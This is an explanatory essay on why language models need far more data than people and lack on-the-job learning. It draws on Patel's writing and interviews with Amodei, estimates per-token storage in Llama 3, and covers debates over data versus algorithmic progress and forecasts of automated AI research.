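The size of the genome and the speed at which people learn recently invented skills suggest that evolution mainly supplied a way of learning, not knowledge. The cost of teaching models professional work also supports this, though less clearly.

That would explain why people need so little data, but models still lack what evolution found, which is a real shortcoming. The small genome suggests that the missing part is compact, since it has to fit in less than a gigabyte along with the instructions for the rest of the body. It could still be hard to find, because according to the LessWrong post, the human reward system took hundreds of millions of years of selection, and engineers would need some substitute for that search, such as hand design or meta-learning. Until they have one, a company that needs hundreds of experts to teach its model a skill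 has to pay them all, regardless of why a human trainee could have learned it from one.

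## How does the comparison bear on learning on the job?

The comparison between evolution and pretraining could account for the data a model needs before release, but it doesn't explain why the model learns nothing lasting afterwards. A person keeps learning for decades after birth, while a model's weights normally stop changing when its developer releases it. Whatever the model picks up in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless it is saved somewhere.

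### A forgetful model and a slow one

Continual learning means learning from experience while in use and retaining what was learned, as an employee does. A model could have this ability without sample efficiency, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. Imagine a bookkeeping firm that tries out two models. The first files the firm's odd invoices properly after only two corrections, but needs the same corrections again the next morning. The second updates its weights every night and retains every lesson, but needs 5,000 examples for each one. If the firm produces ten corrections a week, the second model will take almost ten years to learn one lesson.

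Only the slow model is evidence against the comparison with evolution. If pretraining had done for it what evolution did for people, it shouldn't need 5,000 examples of anything. The forgetful model might have started out as well prepared to learn as a newborn and only lack a way to store what it learns.

Patel's main complaint about language models in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) was their lack of continual learning, which he called "a huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make them useful for his podcast, on jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten and was bothered that they did not improve. A user can rewrite the instructions but can't coach the model. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next one.

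His example from writing separates the two problems. When he drafts an essay with a model, the first few paragraphs it writes are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it the result. After about four paragraphs, it starts making good suggestions. That is very little data, and a new human assistant might not learn his taste any faster. But the model loses everything it learned when the session ends.

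The obvious remedy is for the model to keep notes, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already condensed long sessions into summaries. Patel expected this to work badly outside software, where much of what people learn is hard to put into words. Even in software, the agent often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Reinforcement learning is another possible remedy, but Patel's human editors improved by noticing small things, without anyone building an RL environment (a practice task with automatic grading) for each part of their work. He could imagine a model turning his feedback into practice problems for itself, but thought this sounded "really hard".

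Patel put even odds on an AI being able, by 2032, to learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does. Once AI could do this, he expected the value of models to jump suddenly, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. If AI progress stopped in 2025, he thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

### One worry or two

Patel's concern about sample efficiency overlapped with his concern about continual learning rather than replacing it, although his June 2026 essay defines intelligence as sample efficiency and never mentions continual learning by name. In June 2025 he had already written that he had seen no public evidence of models needing less data, which was one of his reasons for doubting that they would soon operate computers reliably. He named both gaps in October 2025, and in November he asked Sutskever whether they might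 be related.

In December 2025, Patel argued that building skills into models ahead of time would be pointless if AI that learns like humans were near. His argument holds only if such an AI could both pick up a skill quickly and keep it.

By November 2026 Patel was treating them as a single complaint. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack "basic learning capabilities" and that this makes them less productive. He returned to his example from 2025, saying that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor.

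It makes sense to shift the focus to sample efficiency because a job provides only a few examples of most lessons. A model that updates its weights at work gains little unless it can learn from those few examples. The slow bookkeeping model, for instance, is useless to the firm even though it learns continually.

### Patel's exchange with Amodei

In the February 2026 interview, Patel put the December argument to Amodei as a paraphrase of Sutton. Patel said a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser.

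Amodei didn't think reinforcement learning raised a new problem. He recalled that GPT-1 trained on about a billion words of narrow literary text, probably fan fiction, and that getting better at that text didn't make it much better at other kinds of text. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web. He expected the same to happen with reinforcement learning as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

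Patel's partial answer to the puzzle of the trillions of tokens was that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in life. He extended this to reinforcement learning, saying that a model's training stages fall between the human ones and that some human ways of learning have no counterpart in models. Learning on the job looks like one of these, because nothing a model learns after release lasts.

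Patel then used the comparison to question current practice. He asked why companies are building environments to teach models how to use Slack or a particular programming interface if training is like evolution, so its wastefulness is fine, and a very efficient learner comes out at the end.

Amodei answered that Anthropic isn't trying to teach every skill, just as pretraining isn't meant to show a model every way of putting words together. Anthropic collects many tasks so that the model will generalise beyond them. He remembered giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

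This answer removes the contradiction. If reinforcement learning belongs to the evolutionary stage, a company can sensibly build environments now to get a quick learner later. But it also means that the evolutionary stage is still running, and that companies are using it to teach ordinary office skills, such as using Slack, which people learn without any change to their genome. Amodei's view implies that each further skill should need fewer new environments than the last, but he gave no figures for that. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on expert data, but this doesn't settle the question, because they could be paying for the variety he describes or making up for models' failure to generalise so far.

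### Six months of experience

Later in the interview, Patel asked when a model would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his preferences and his audience's. Amodei thought the model mostly needed to get better at using a computer. It could then look through past interviews, earlier edits and listeners' comments, and ask the staff questions. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, models' scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

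Patel said that wouldn't be enough. Choosing clips from a transcript needs no computer skills, yet he still hired people to do it. The quality of the models' work had risen from five out of ten to seven in a year, but he couldn't help them improve.

Amodei pointed to coding, where users of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new engineer might take six months to understand the company's code, while the model just reads it. Patel replied that code is unusual because it is a written memory of the work, and few other jobs have one. The coding example shows that reading can replace months of experience when someone has written that experience down, but a video editor's sense of what an audience likes mostly isn't written down.

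Amodei thought that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that they would at least bring in trillions of dollars. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His one concrete suggestion was to lengthen the context, the input a model can work from at once. Patel objected that contexts had hardly grown in about two years and that models reportedly get worse as their contexts fill up. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said that training on longer inputs should help. He guessed that models would match the experienced editor in one to three years.

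Judging by Patel's own figures, length may be the smaller part of the problem. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that comes to 2 million words, roughly twice the million-token context that Amodei described. Patel spoke of 10 to 100 million tokens, which is more realistic for an editor who spends the day watching video. For a job done mainly in words, how well the model uses a long input and whether anyone saves that input matter more than its length.

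### What a token leaves behind

Patel told Karpathy that Llama 3 stores 35 million times as much information per token during a session as it does during pretraining. For pretraining, the model's 70 billion parameters take up 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits in all. Dividing that by its 15 trillion training tokens gives about 0.07 bits per token.

During a session, the model keeps a record of each token for use in processing later ones. Each record consists of two lists of 128 numbers for each of eight groups of attention heads (the parts that use information from earlier text) in each of 80 layers. That makes 163,840 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits. Dividing that by 0.07 gives roughly Patel's figure.

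A model can keep a detailed record of everything in the current session, but its weights can keep only a little detail from most of its training text. This fits Patel's experience that a model adapts to his style within a few paragraphs and then loses that adaptation.

But the 35-million-fold ratio overstates how much more the model learns from a token in its context. The model computes the record from the text and its own fixed weights, so the record can't hold more new information than the text does. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. If we count only new information, the ratio is at most a little over 200. The rest of the record is the model's interpretation of the token, based on what it learned in pretraining.

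The pretraining figure also depends on how long the developer trains the model. If Meta had stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, the same weights would have had room for 0.8 bits per token, more than ten times the actual figure, but the model would not have learned any better.

The calculation helps explain why developers can't solve continual learning by never deleting a session. At 320 kilobytes a token, the record of a million tokens takes up more than 300 gigabytes, over twice the size of the model's weights. Newer designs store less, but a model that learned for years would still have to condense its experience into something smaller. In Patel's experience with summaries, the condensing went wrong.

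### Training once for billions of sessions

Poor sample efficiency may not matter much commercially. Patel writes that nobody would train a human student who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. A model can read them all, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. A skill that cost $100 million to teach would add ten cents to each of a billion sessions.

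That works for skills that many customers need but not for what a single employer wants, because a lesson about one podcast's audience, for example, is useful in only a few sessions at one company. Much of what people learn on the job is this specific, so spreading the cost can make up for slow learning in general training but not for the lack of continual learning.

Patel also thinks some jobs regularly bring up problems unlike anything in the training data. He considers software engineering one of these jobs and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the AI companies' plan for such jobs is to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

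### Data, algorithms and compute

Outsiders can't easily tell whether models are already becoming more sample-efficient. In June 2026, Patel wrote that recent progress had come mainly from more and better data. He cited an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Rivals can collect training data by querying a published model, he argued, but they can't copy its training tricks that way, so data must account for most of the progress. This inference is suggestive at best, since tricks also spread when researchers change jobs or publish.

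He tested the idea more directly that September with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. Better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold, so a model needed only a twelfth of the computing power to do as well on a set of fairly easy tests. Better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better recipes mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible.

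Three months later, Anthropic's chief science officer seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said rapid algorithmic progress was why most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

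Some of this disagreement is about labels. People often use "algorithmic progress" for anything that gets more ability from the same computing power, including better data. Reinforcement learning is just as hard to classify. Radar Digital gives three successive Claude Sonnet models as an example of what it adds. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Patel would attribute much of that gain to data, because he regards reinforcement learning as a way to generate good training examples.

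A model can need less compute without needing less data. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. With 10²⁶ operations, a developer could still train a model that uses 167 billion parameters per token on 100 trillion tokens. If the 3.7-fold gain from better recipes were split equally between smaller models and less data, the number of tokens would fall only 1.9-fold. The gap in data between models and people is at least several thousand times larger than that.

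The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, which it measured on a fixed sample of its own code, leave the same uncertainty. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

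Even if the acceleration is real, the chart plots loss against release date, not the amount of data. More text, better text or a larger model could all have lowered the loss. A model would have come closer to learning as efficiently as a person only if it learned more from each token.

### A shorter forecast with the gap still open

Patel shortened his forecast considerably in November 2026, although he hadn't decided that models learn well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If that includes learning on the job, the 2032 date he had given even odds was too late.

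His main reason is that in about three years, models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They are best at well-defined problems, and he accepts that there is little evidence that they ask deep new questions. But he thinks AI research depends less on such questions than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure both.

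The shorter forecast therefore doesn't require closing the gap in learning first, because models that need enormous amounts of data could still do the research that produces models that need far less. In his reply to objections, Patel suggested measuring progress partly by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He thinks this speed is one of the main ways people still differ from models. With a measure like that, automated researchers could search directly for a better way of learning, the kind of search evolution carried out over hundreds of millions of years.

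A reader objected that someone must first turn vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on, and that this takes data of its own. Patel answered that public pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. That answer is weaker for professional skills, since he described in his June essay how hundreds of specialists write the examples for each skill.

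Continual learning may also be slower to improve than sample efficiency. An automated researcher can find out within hours whether a model picks up a new game quickly, but it would need about six months to find out whether the model has learned an employer's taste over six months, unless someone can build a convincing simulation of the job.
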